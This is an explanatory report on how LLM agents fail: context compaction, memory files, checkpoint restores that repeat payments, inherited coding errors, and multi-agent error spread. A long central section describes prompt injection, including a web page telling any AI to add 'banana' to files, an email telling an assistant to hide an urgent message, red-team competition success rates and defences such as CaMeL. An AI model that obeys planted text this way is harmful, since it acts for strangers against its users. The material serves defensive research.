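Two 2026 benchmarks measure how compaction relates to success on coding tasks, though neither counts lost instructions. In *CHAINSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) had seven models fix series of related bugs with either the full history or, once the context passed 50,000 tokens, a summary plus the 50 most recent messages. Results were about equal when each bug started from correct code (61% and 62%). When each bug started from the agent's own earlier fixes, the agents solved 41% with the full history and 38% with summaries.

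Jin and colleagues suggest that summaries lose information. However, the conversation in those runs restarted before every bug, so a summary could lose only details of the current one. In another set of runs, the conversation carried over from bug to bug, so the summaries had more to lose, but the gap was only about one point.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Among stages with similar numbers of tool calls, success rates differed by five or six points between those with compaction and those without. The comparison was not controlled, and harder stages may trigger compaction more often.

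The average drop in coding success therefore looks modest. But these benchmarks score the finished code, so they would not detect a broken rule like Yue's unless it also made a test fail.

### Memory between sessions

After the deletion, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a file called `MEMORY.md`. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that her original order had existed only in the chat, whereas the file's contents survive compaction. If an entry in the file is wrong, the error survives too.

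Coding agents vary widely in what they keep between sessions. Five of the 13 that Rombaut examined, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, learn nothing across sessions. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model can write its own instructions, which the harness loads into future sessions. Codex CLI does this in the background. One model extracts memories from recent sessions, and another consolidates them. Codex CLI ranks memories by how much it uses them and removes stale ones.

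Suppose the invoice agent saved its wrong diagnosis as "invoice totals run before the tax rate loads". An agent starting work on a different invoice bug a week later would read this alongside the project's rules before it opened any file, with no link to the incomplete search that produced it. Codex CLI's ranking might help preserve such an entry, since a wrong memory can still be used often. Errors can also spread between products, because Cline reads rule files written for Cursor and Windsurf.

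OpenCode takes another approach and saves the whole session, including tool outputs, so that a user can resume it later. This preserves the evidence along with the conclusion. It also brings back the old mistakes, which can make new ones more likely through self-conditioning. Rombaut describes these designs from their code and does not measure how often they store something false. (An attacker can also plant instructions in memory, which the next section covers.)

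### Restoring only part of the state

A checkpoint can return an agent to a point before an error, but it usually covers only part of what the agent depends on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems, including E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments called sandboxes.

| System | What a checkpoint covers | What happens on restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Later steps run again, including their model and tool calls |
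| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agent memory | Work continues without repeating completed tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | The files go back, but only the latest turn of the conversation does |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the conversation | The user restores the files, the conversation or both |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, memory and running programs | A new sandbox starts in the saved state |

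Suppose an agent in Cline corrects the invoice code, runs the test and sees it pass. The user then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation. The files and the conversation are both accurate, but they come from different points in the project's history. Together they wrongly imply that the old code passes the test, so the agent may submit that code without testing it again.

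Wu and colleagues produced a more serious version in Hermes. An agent removed malicious code from a project and checked the result. A rollback then restored the malicious code but left the record of the successful check in place, and the agent released the project as clean.

To see how common such mismatches are, the researchers used DeepSeek-V4 to run 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems and restored one random checkpoint per run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, something that mattered later was missing from the checkpoint and was in a different state after the restore. In 28%, the restored parts contradicted each other. All the contradictions were in Hermes and Cline, where they affected about 70% of runs. E2B had neither problem because it saves the whole sandbox at once.

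In 68% of runs, the agent also repeated the steps after the checkpoint differently, in a way that could change the result. A second attempt can therefore avoid an error or make a new one. All these percentages count such differences, not resumed tasks that failed. An agent that reruns its test after a restore may find the mismatch and correct it.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Even a complete copy of the agent's machine does not cover the bank, the mail server or the customer's inbox. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can lead to a double payment:

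1. The harness saves a checkpoint before the agent makes a $500 transfer.
2. The agent sends the transfer with a random reference number, and the bank pays.
3. The run crashes, and the harness restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer has not happened.
4. The agent sends the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank pays again.

Many services guard against accidental repeats by ignoring a second request with the same identifier. This works for an ordinary program that stores the identifier and resends an exact copy of its request. But an LLM agent restored from a saved state writes the request again, and the identifier or wording can change. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't guarantee identical text, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output.

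Zheng and colleagues tested this in a simulated bank, using Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs with a restore made a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test confirms the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs in practice. An outsider who controls a service that the agent uses could also cause the crash on purpose.

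Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In the same test setup, a server that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it a second time in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

The researchers also found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks and products. Not all of these came from restores. For example, some Claude Code users reported that tools ran twice after the user gave permission. The reports show that duplicate actions are a familiar problem, but they don't show that checkpoints are the main cause.

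Changing when the harness saves its progress does not solve the problem. A crash between the payment and the save leads to a second payment if the harness saves afterwards, and to no payment if it saves first. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and other lasting changes, and forced a crash in that gap. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the harness saved afterwards and in 93 when it saved first.

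In the main test, only 2.3% of runs had an outside effect missing from the restored record, largely because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services. This figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the problem would occur in an agent that handles email or invoices all day.

A safer design records the effect itself. A harness can create the payment's identifier before the checkpoint and reuse it, if the bank checks for duplicates. *ACRFence* proposes a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as a logged one, the agent would get the old response and the action would not run again. If it differed, for example in the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues have not evaluated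 this proposal, and the comparing model could misjudge a request. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related system, Crab, which gives a restored agent stored responses so it does not repeat completed actions.

### Errors that stay in the code

Files carry errors forward even when nothing crashes or is restored. The ChainSWE benchmark contains 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 series of related bugs. Jin and colleagues gave each agent the bugs one at a time under two conditions. In one, the researchers first applied the human developers' fixes for all earlier bugs. In the other, the agent built on its own earlier fixes, right or wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, averaged over three ways of managing context.

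| Starting code | First bug solved (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |

The later bugs were no harder in themselves. The other six models' scores fell similarly when they built on their own work. Keeping the conversation from earlier bugs raised GPT-5.5's score by almost five points on average but did little for the others.

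When agents with full history built on their own fixes, they failed on 663 second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases (48%), the same model had solved the bug when it started from the developers' code, so Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the state left by earlier fixes. The share was 43% for second bugs and 52% for third bugs. Some of these 318 failures may be due to chance, because an agent that solves a bug only some of the time can succeed under one condition and fail under the other.

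Where the researchers could trace the problem to a single shared file, earlier fixes had changed too little about nine times as often as they had changed too much. In one series, the agent edited two files named in the bug report but left out supporting changes that the developers had made in three others. A later test failed as a result, even though the agent's next fix was correct. An agent that made the opposite error rewrote three unrelated files, and a later fix to two of them failed all eight of its tests.

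"Too little" here means less than the developers changed. An agent could do everything the bug report asked and still change less than the developers did, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements nobody could infer from the earlier reports. The nine-to-one ratio therefore doesn't measure careless work.

FeatureArc reduces this problem by giving agents detailed specifications. Each of its 73 tasks extends one software feature in 2 to 10 stages, and agents are not told whether earlier stages passed. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70% of stages that followed a success and 23% of those that followed a failure. Wang and colleagues found inherited defects in 73% of failed later stages, and in 47% they were the whole cause. The 47% is close to the ChainSWE figure, although here language models judged the causes and a researcher checked a sample.

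In 95% of cases after a failed stage, the agents never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a larger obstacle than repair. Even when an agent's own tests passed in a stage that followed a failure, the hidden tests for the new behaviour failed about three times in four.

### Recording what depends on what

An ordinary loop does not record which later results relied on an earlier one. If someone finds the missing tax setting a week later, the harness cannot list the summaries, memory entries and reports that assumed a rate of 8%. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes a structure that could make such a list possible. It divides the work into nodes, and each node declares what it reads and saves its result. The links between nodes form a graph without cycles.

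Each node *v* gets an identifier

*k*ᵥ = *h*(*σ*ᵥ, *x*ᵥ, {*k*ᵤ}),

where *σ*ᵥ is the node's definition, *x*ᵥ its input, {*k*ᵤ} the identifiers of the nodes it depends on, and *h* a function that turns all of these into a short fingerprint. If nothing in the brackets changes, the system reuses the saved result. A change gives the node a new identifier, and with it every node that depends on it, so the system runs those again and leaves the rest alone.

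Rosen and Rosen, of the company ThruWire, compared this method with loops on two tasks that involved updating a policy memo. When the update was irrelevant to the memo, the graph left the memo unchanged in every run, while the loops rewrote it and often brought in unrelated material. When the researchers changed an intermediate document, every system's final memo reflected the change, but only the graph kept all the other documents consistent with it.

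The first result follows almost directly from the design, since a system that reuses a saved memo cannot alter it. Two small writing tasks also provide little evidence about debugging or other work where the next step depends on an unexpected finding. The model writes the content of each node but cannot decide which nodes exist or read anything that a node has not declared. If the invoice graph had no node for test settings, the model could not add one after seeing an unexpected total, whereas an agent in a ReAct loop could open the settings file.

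The graph also reuses saved results whether or not they are correct. A node that saved the 20-line search result would supply it to every later node until someone changed the search or its inputs. The system could then identify which documents to regenerate, but an email already sent with the wrong diagnosis would need a separate correction.

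## How hostile text in tool results steers the loop

Anyone who can write text that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file, can try to choose the agent's next action. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It works because observations enter the same context as the developer's instructions and the user's request, and the model chooses its next action based on all of that text. In tests from late 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded about 2% of the time against the most resistant models and more than 90% against the least resistant one.

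The problem is almost as old as LLM agents. According to *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023 and demonstrated data theft in deployed systems. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, measured it on 97 tasks for assistants with tools such as email, banking and calendars.

### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose someone asks the invoice agent to fix the program's tax rounding by following a tax library's online documentation. The page explains the rounding rules. Further down, the page has text asking any AI system that reads it to put the word "banana" at the top of every file it edits.

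| Step | What the model requests | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the documentation page | The rounding rules and the sentence about "banana" |
| 2 | Correct the rounding in `invoice.py` and put "banana" in a comment at the top | The edit succeeded |
| 3 | Run the test | The test passed |
| 4 | Make the same two changes in `receipt.py` | The edit succeeded |

The harness carries out the edit at step 2 because it is a well-formed request to a tool that the agent is allowed to use. The tool call does not record that the extra comment came from a stranger's web page.

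Harnesses label tool results as such, and developers train models to give them less authority than the user's request. But the model has only learned this distinction, and nothing in the basic loop enforces it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to keep instructions and data apart "instruction boundary collapse".

If the model follows an injected instruction once, the rest of the run can be affected. The sentence about "banana" stays in the context until compaction removes it, so the model reads it again before every later edit. By step 4, the context also contains an edit in which the model followed the sentence, and the model may continue that pattern. A summary might then record a stranger's request as a project rule that files start with "banana", and a memory entry could carry that rule into later sessions. A hostile instruction can persist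 in the same ways, but it might tell the model to copy a private file or switch off a security check.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, models that took more steps tended to be easier to attack, but task length made no difference for any given model. This suggests that longer tasks are not riskier just because the model rereads the hostile text more often.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings with simulated tools. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored each result, and human experts handled appeals.

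Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every way the competition tested. Many of these attacks were direct, meaning the participant typed to the agent as its user. This section is about indirect attacks, in which the participant planted text in material the agent would read, such as a log file.

| Type of violation | Direct attacks, success per session (%) | Indirect attacks, success per session (%) |
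|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All types | 5.7 | 27.1 |

These rates are higher than 3.4% because one session could include several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, though part of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios.

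The organisers then tested 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour raised this to nearly 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were more likely to work on others.

Gray Swan's second large competition, in late 2025, used only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant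 to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not comparable with the 27.1% from the first competition, which counts sessions rather than attempts. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve with one attempt. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work.

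The second competition showed a clear pattern in how attacks transferred. The 44 attacks in the follow-up test that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past a robust model therefore has a good chance against the rest. (A later section covers what such shared weaknesses mean for separate deployments.)

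### Rates for 2026 models

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly and uses attacks from its competitions in its benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports six rounds up to August 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives results on one of these benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the newest scores, which come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

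| Model | Attacks that succeeded on one attempt (%) | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts (%) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0 | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 2.3 | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not given | 94.3 | December 2026 |

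The July and December figures may come from different versions of the benchmark, because Gray Swan's changelog lists a version 2.0. The small difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon therefore means little. The gap between either of them and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, is far too large for a new version alone to explain.

All of these scores also depend on tests by one company, Gray Swan. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but AI developers have sponsored its competitions. Developers' own reports are hard to compare. When VentureBeat reviewed system cards in 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

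In a separate study, Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University planted hostile instructions in files, terminal output and other material, then ran 19 models in mini-SWE-agent on 40 tasks. A language model judged that the attack had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in an average of 19.6% of attacked runs. Rates for the 19 models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average was 15.4% when measured by programs that checked for specific signs of harm. These are rates per run, and the attacker could not retry. The sample included several small or old models, and its newest, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the leading models.

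The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

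Opus 5 did much better in this kind of work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tests found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result covers only Anthropic's own software and the attacks Anthropic tried. The article also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### How a low rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is

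1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, this gives about 3% for 15 attempts, somewhat more than the measured 2.0%. The difference becomes much larger over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts with very strong attacks:

| Attempts | Predicted from the first attempt (%) | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
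|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 99.2 | 63 |

The formula overestimates the risk, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A mix of easy and hard tasks distorts time-horizon curves in the same way.

An attacker with many targets doesn't need to compromise the agents that are hard to attack. If hostile emails reach 10,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of working, 20 will work on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. This estimate assumes the emails are as effective as the benchmark's attacks, which came from people with time to experiment.

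### Where each defence acts

| Defence | Part of the loop it changes | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | How the model chooses the next action | Succeed some of the time |
| Filtering or marking observations | What enters the context, and how it looks | Get past the filter, or work despite the marking |
| Fixing the plan first | When the agent chooses its actions | Change the content and arguments of planned actions |
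| Separating control from data | Which text can influence which decisions | Supply false information |
| Limiting permissions | What the harness will execute | Misuse whatever the agent may still do |

Training a model to resist hostile text leaves the loop unchanged, so the agent can still respond to unexpected results. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses before release and make its models more robust.

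The differences between models suggest that training matters more than general ability for resisting attacks. In the second competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all models, the link between science scores and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance. Even a well-trained model can still fail, though the probability is low.

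A guard model can filter each observation before the agent chooses its next action, blocking anything that looks like an attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' hardest cases, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% of the time with guard models designed for chat safety. Stricter instructions in the agent's own prompt worked better, reducing the success rate to 14.3%, but they made some models less useful.

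*Spotlighting* marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested it against attacks that tamper with the user's task. Spotlighting reduced attack success by at most three percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made no difference for Kimi K2.5. When there was no attack, the agents completed at least as many tasks with spotlighting as without it.

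Results like these can make a defence look better than it is if the attacker has not adapted to it. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

### What a fixed plan protects

In a plan-then-execute agent, the model chooses the actions before it reads any outside text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this to control-flow integrity, a property of conventional software that stops an attacker from changing the order in which a program's instructions run. If the plan is to open a web page and summarise it, nothing on the page can add a step that sends an email.

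The plan does not protect the data that passes between its steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the website can put a fraudulent link in the report, and the agent will follow its plan correctly and send the link to the chief executive. Tool-call arguments can be exposed too. If the plan takes the recipient's address from a document, whoever wrote the document can choose who receives the email.

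The protection also depends on keeping the plan fixed. If the agent replans after reading a hostile page, the page can influence the new plan. If each planned step is itself a small ReAct loop, hostile text can steer the actions within that step. The plan modes in coding products don't provide this protection, because the agent reads project files before it writes the plan.

### Separating control from data

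Using two models can protect more than the order of actions. A privileged model plans the work and never reads outside text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but can only return data in a strict format, such as a date or a price from a web page, which leaves little room for an instruction. If it could return free text, its summary might include a hostile sentence from the page.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a check on where data goes:

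1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program.
2. The quarantined model extracts the values that the program needs from outside text.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether a security policy allows those values to go to that tool.

A data-flow policy could, for instance, prevent the agent from sending a confidential file to an address that came from a web page. A fixed plan alone would not. Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information flows, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But neither a fixed plan nor a data-flow policy can verify that the data is true. If the tax library's documentation gave the wrong rounding rule, the agent would still apply it.

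This protection made the agent somewhat less useful, as CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks and an undefended system solved 84%. The loss could be much larger in other work. AgentDojo's tasks are mostly requests to a personal assistant, and for many of them a model can write the program in advance. The agent investigating `test_invoice_total` could not have written its program in advance, because it learned which file to open only from the test result.

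For some requests, the agent cannot plan until it reads outside text. If a user says "do what Maria asks in her email", the email is both untrusted data and the source of the instructions. The agent can do the task only if it lets the email choose its actions, but then it will also follow an attacker who has taken over Maria's account. Replanning restores some flexibility, but hostile text that the planner has read can make each new plan unsafe.

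### Limiting what the agent can do

Limits on permissions work with any loop, including ReAct. They reduce the damage when the model follows hostile text, although they do not make it less likely to do so. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tools that its current step requires. An agent adding up costs would have a calculator but no email tool, even if its next step is to email the result. They also recommend that a person approve high-risk actions.

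This is harder in coding, where one general tool can do almost everything. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the agents worked entirely through the command line, which can edit a file, install a program or contact another server. Removing that tool would have stopped the legitimate work too, so a useful limit has to apply to individual commands, files and network connections.

An agent with narrow permissions can still take some harmful actions. The harmful actions in the second competition were all related to the agent's task. An assistant that manages email must be able to mark messages as read, and in the deadline scenario it needed only that permission to hide the urgent message from the user.

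## How errors pass from one agent to another

An agent that takes over work from another agent usually gets a short text without the tool results behind it. If the text contains a mistake, the receiving agent may not be able to notice it without checking the original source. But in a 2026 experiment with short chains of models, later models corrected or weakened more false claims than they made worse, although they also lost some accurate detail.

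### What crosses a handoff

A coordinator sends a task description down to a worker, and the worker sends a result or summary back up. Some systems also have a shared memory, where any agent can read what another has written. Suppose a coordinator gives the invoice investigation to one worker and the repair to another:

| Handoff | Text that the receiver gets | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
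| First worker to coordinator | The program computes the total before it loads the tax rate | The worker inferred this from a search that returned exactly 20 lines |
| Coordinator to second worker | Change the code so that it loads the tax rate first | Nobody has tested the diagnosis |
| Second worker to shared memory | Invoice code must load the tax rate first | Which agent wrote this, and on what evidence |

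The claim gets firmer each time it is passed on. It starts as an inference, reaches the coordinator as a finding, and reaches the second worker as an order. The second worker could still discover the mistake, because the test would keep failing after the repair, but it might well look for the problem in its own edit before questioning the task.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains this kind of loss with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The theorem implies that processing a message cannot recover information about the original that the message does not contain. The coordinator therefore cannot learn about the three missing search results by reasoning about the worker's summary, and someone has to search the project again. The worker could attach its full search output to the summary, but this fills the coordinator's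 context, and keeping that context small is often a reason to delegate.

Agents can also misjudge what the receiving agent already knows. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among six ways in which groups of agents fail even when one organisation controls all of them. In the paper's example, a company's agent for processing new hires has to coordinate with agents that set up computer access and payroll. If the first agent knew that a start date was provisional but passed on only the date, the others would treat it as final.

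*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted agents' failed attempts to solve puzzles together. The largest groups included 109 cases in which agents made a move without confirming the layout, 78 in which they gave incomplete information about an object's attributes, and 64 in which they stated a wrong count without confirming it. Four expert annotators often disagreed about whether agents had properly grounded their statements (kappa of about 0.4), so these groups are only a rough guide.

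Better handoffs would not prevent every failure of this kind. In almost all the failed team runs that Wang and colleagues studied, at least one agent had received the evidence against the error but did not use it.

### Chains, coordinators and discussions

How far an error can travel depends on which agents read each other's output.

| Arrangement | Where an error can go | Which agent could catch it |
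|---|---|---|
| Chain | To the next agent, and from there to all later ones | Any later agent that can check the original evidence |
| Coordinator-worker | From a worker to the coordinator, or from the coordinator to every worker | The coordinator, if it compares or checks the results |
| Group discussion | To every member in the next round | Any member that keeps to its own view |

In a chain, an agent may assume that an earlier one has done the checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to estimate a probability. The later stages did not verify that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, yet the chain still produced a confident estimate.

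With a coordinator, a worker's mistake stays out of the other workers' contexts unless the coordinator passes it on. The coordinator's mistakes spread more widely. If it wrongly concludes that the tax rate loads too late and asks three workers to find out why, all three start from that diagnosis, and their agreement is poor evidence that it is correct.

Errors and corrections both spread fastest in a discussion, because every agent reads all the others. With five agents, that makes 20 readings per round. In one case, a correct minority view disappeared during peer critique. In another case from the same study, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. Reid and colleagues use the term "conformity bias" for agents' tendency to reinforce one another's errors, and warn that it can produce a false consensus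 that looks like independent agreement.

An agent in any of these arrangements can pass on an error it did not make. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the step that introduced an error from the steps that carried it and the step where the failure became visible. A later section covers how to tell them apart.

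### What MAST counted

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories. Expert annotators read records of runs and named the problems they found, without starting from a fixed list. They refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them (a kappa of 0.88). A language model then labelled a larger set of more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks.

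| Category | Share of labelled failures (%) | Most common modes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2 | Repeating steps (15.7), not recognising when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4 | Acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8) |
| Task verification | 23.5 | Checking incorrectly (9.1), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

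The runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, so the failure shares could be quite different for today's systems.

Many of the failures counted in MAST could happen to an agent working alone. Even in the category for misalignment between agents, the most common mode is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own action. Withholding information (0.85%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) together make up less than 3% of all failures. Errors could still pass between agents more often than these figures suggest, because neither label covers a worker that accepts a false diagnosis and competently acts on it.

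The share of each failure type also depends on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that act for different people and keep their own private contexts. It finds that repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets do not arise in this setting, because these three MAST modes require a shared process. They make up about 21% of the failures in MAST.

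### Do errors grow along a chain?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors pass between models by sending answers through chains of them. The study ran 250 chains of two models and 250 of three, on ten topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

The researchers split every answer into single factual claims. They compared each claim with a set of reference facts and had a language model judge whether it was supported. They combined these checks into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. A separate factual accuracy score measured how well the claims agreed with the reference facts.

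| Chain | Hallucination score, first model | Hallucination score, last model | Factual accuracy, first model | Factual accuracy, last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three models | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

If errors simply grew at each handoff, the hallucination score would have risen. It fell by about a third in the longer chains. Following individual claims from one model to the next shows why:

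| What happened to the claim | Share of tracked claims (%) |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2 |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3 |
| It became less wrong | 19.4 |
| The next model deleted it | 11.4 |
| It became more wrong | 7.3 |
| It had been right, and the next model spoiled or removed it | 3.8 |
| It changed in some other way | 1.6 |

Deleting a false claim lowers the hallucination score, but a model that cuts doubtful claims also cuts some true ones. This probably explains part of the drop in accuracy.

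The improvement may come as much from the choice of models as from the chain. The average scores for the three models match the averages for the three positions exactly, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's answers might have scored well in any position.

Comparing all six possible orders partly separates the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first but 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped it. The choice of last model also mattered, since chains ending with Llama scored 0.26 or 0.27.

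New evidence had a different effect from rewriting. When a single model answered with the help of retrieved documents, its factual accuracy rose from 0.792 to 0.815, while the three-model chain lowered it to 0.769. (Another table in the paper gives 0.798 for the retrieval system, which is still an increase.)

These chains were also a milder test than most handoffs would be, because every model could see the original question and the full text of earlier answers, and none changed a file or sent a message based on a false claim. Deliberately planting errors would test most directly whether a mistake survives. The design includes runs that do this, as well as chains of five and seven models, but the paper gives no figures for either. The results are evidence against simple amplification of errors in short chains that rewrite factual answers, but they don't settle what happens in longer chains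 or chains of actions.

### When a second agent helps

A second agent can correct the first if it has different evidence or makes different mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, states the condition about evidence formally. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the context that all agents share, *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ the evidence that only one agent each has, and *H* the record of their discussion. If

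*I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*) = 0, then *I*(*Y*; *H* | *S*) = 0.

Here *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) is how much information *B* gives about *A* to someone who already has *C*. If the private evidence adds nothing to the shared context, the discussion adds nothing either. This again follows from the data processing inequality, because the agents can only build their messages from the evidence they have. This assumes that nobody runs a test or consults an outside source during the discussion.

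A second look at the same evidence can still be useful, because a model does not extract everything from its context on the first try. But a single agent can also take a second look. It can reason for longer, or answer several times and take a majority vote. A fair test therefore gives both sides the same amount of computing, and discussions use a lot of it. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the discussion uses as many tokens as

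*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers, where *r* is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents talking for two rounds, with *r* = 0.5, use as much as 20 independent answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies, comparing multi-agent systems with single agents that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did worse in eight of the nine studies. They had beaten a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those no longer showed an advantage when the single agent could sample several answers.

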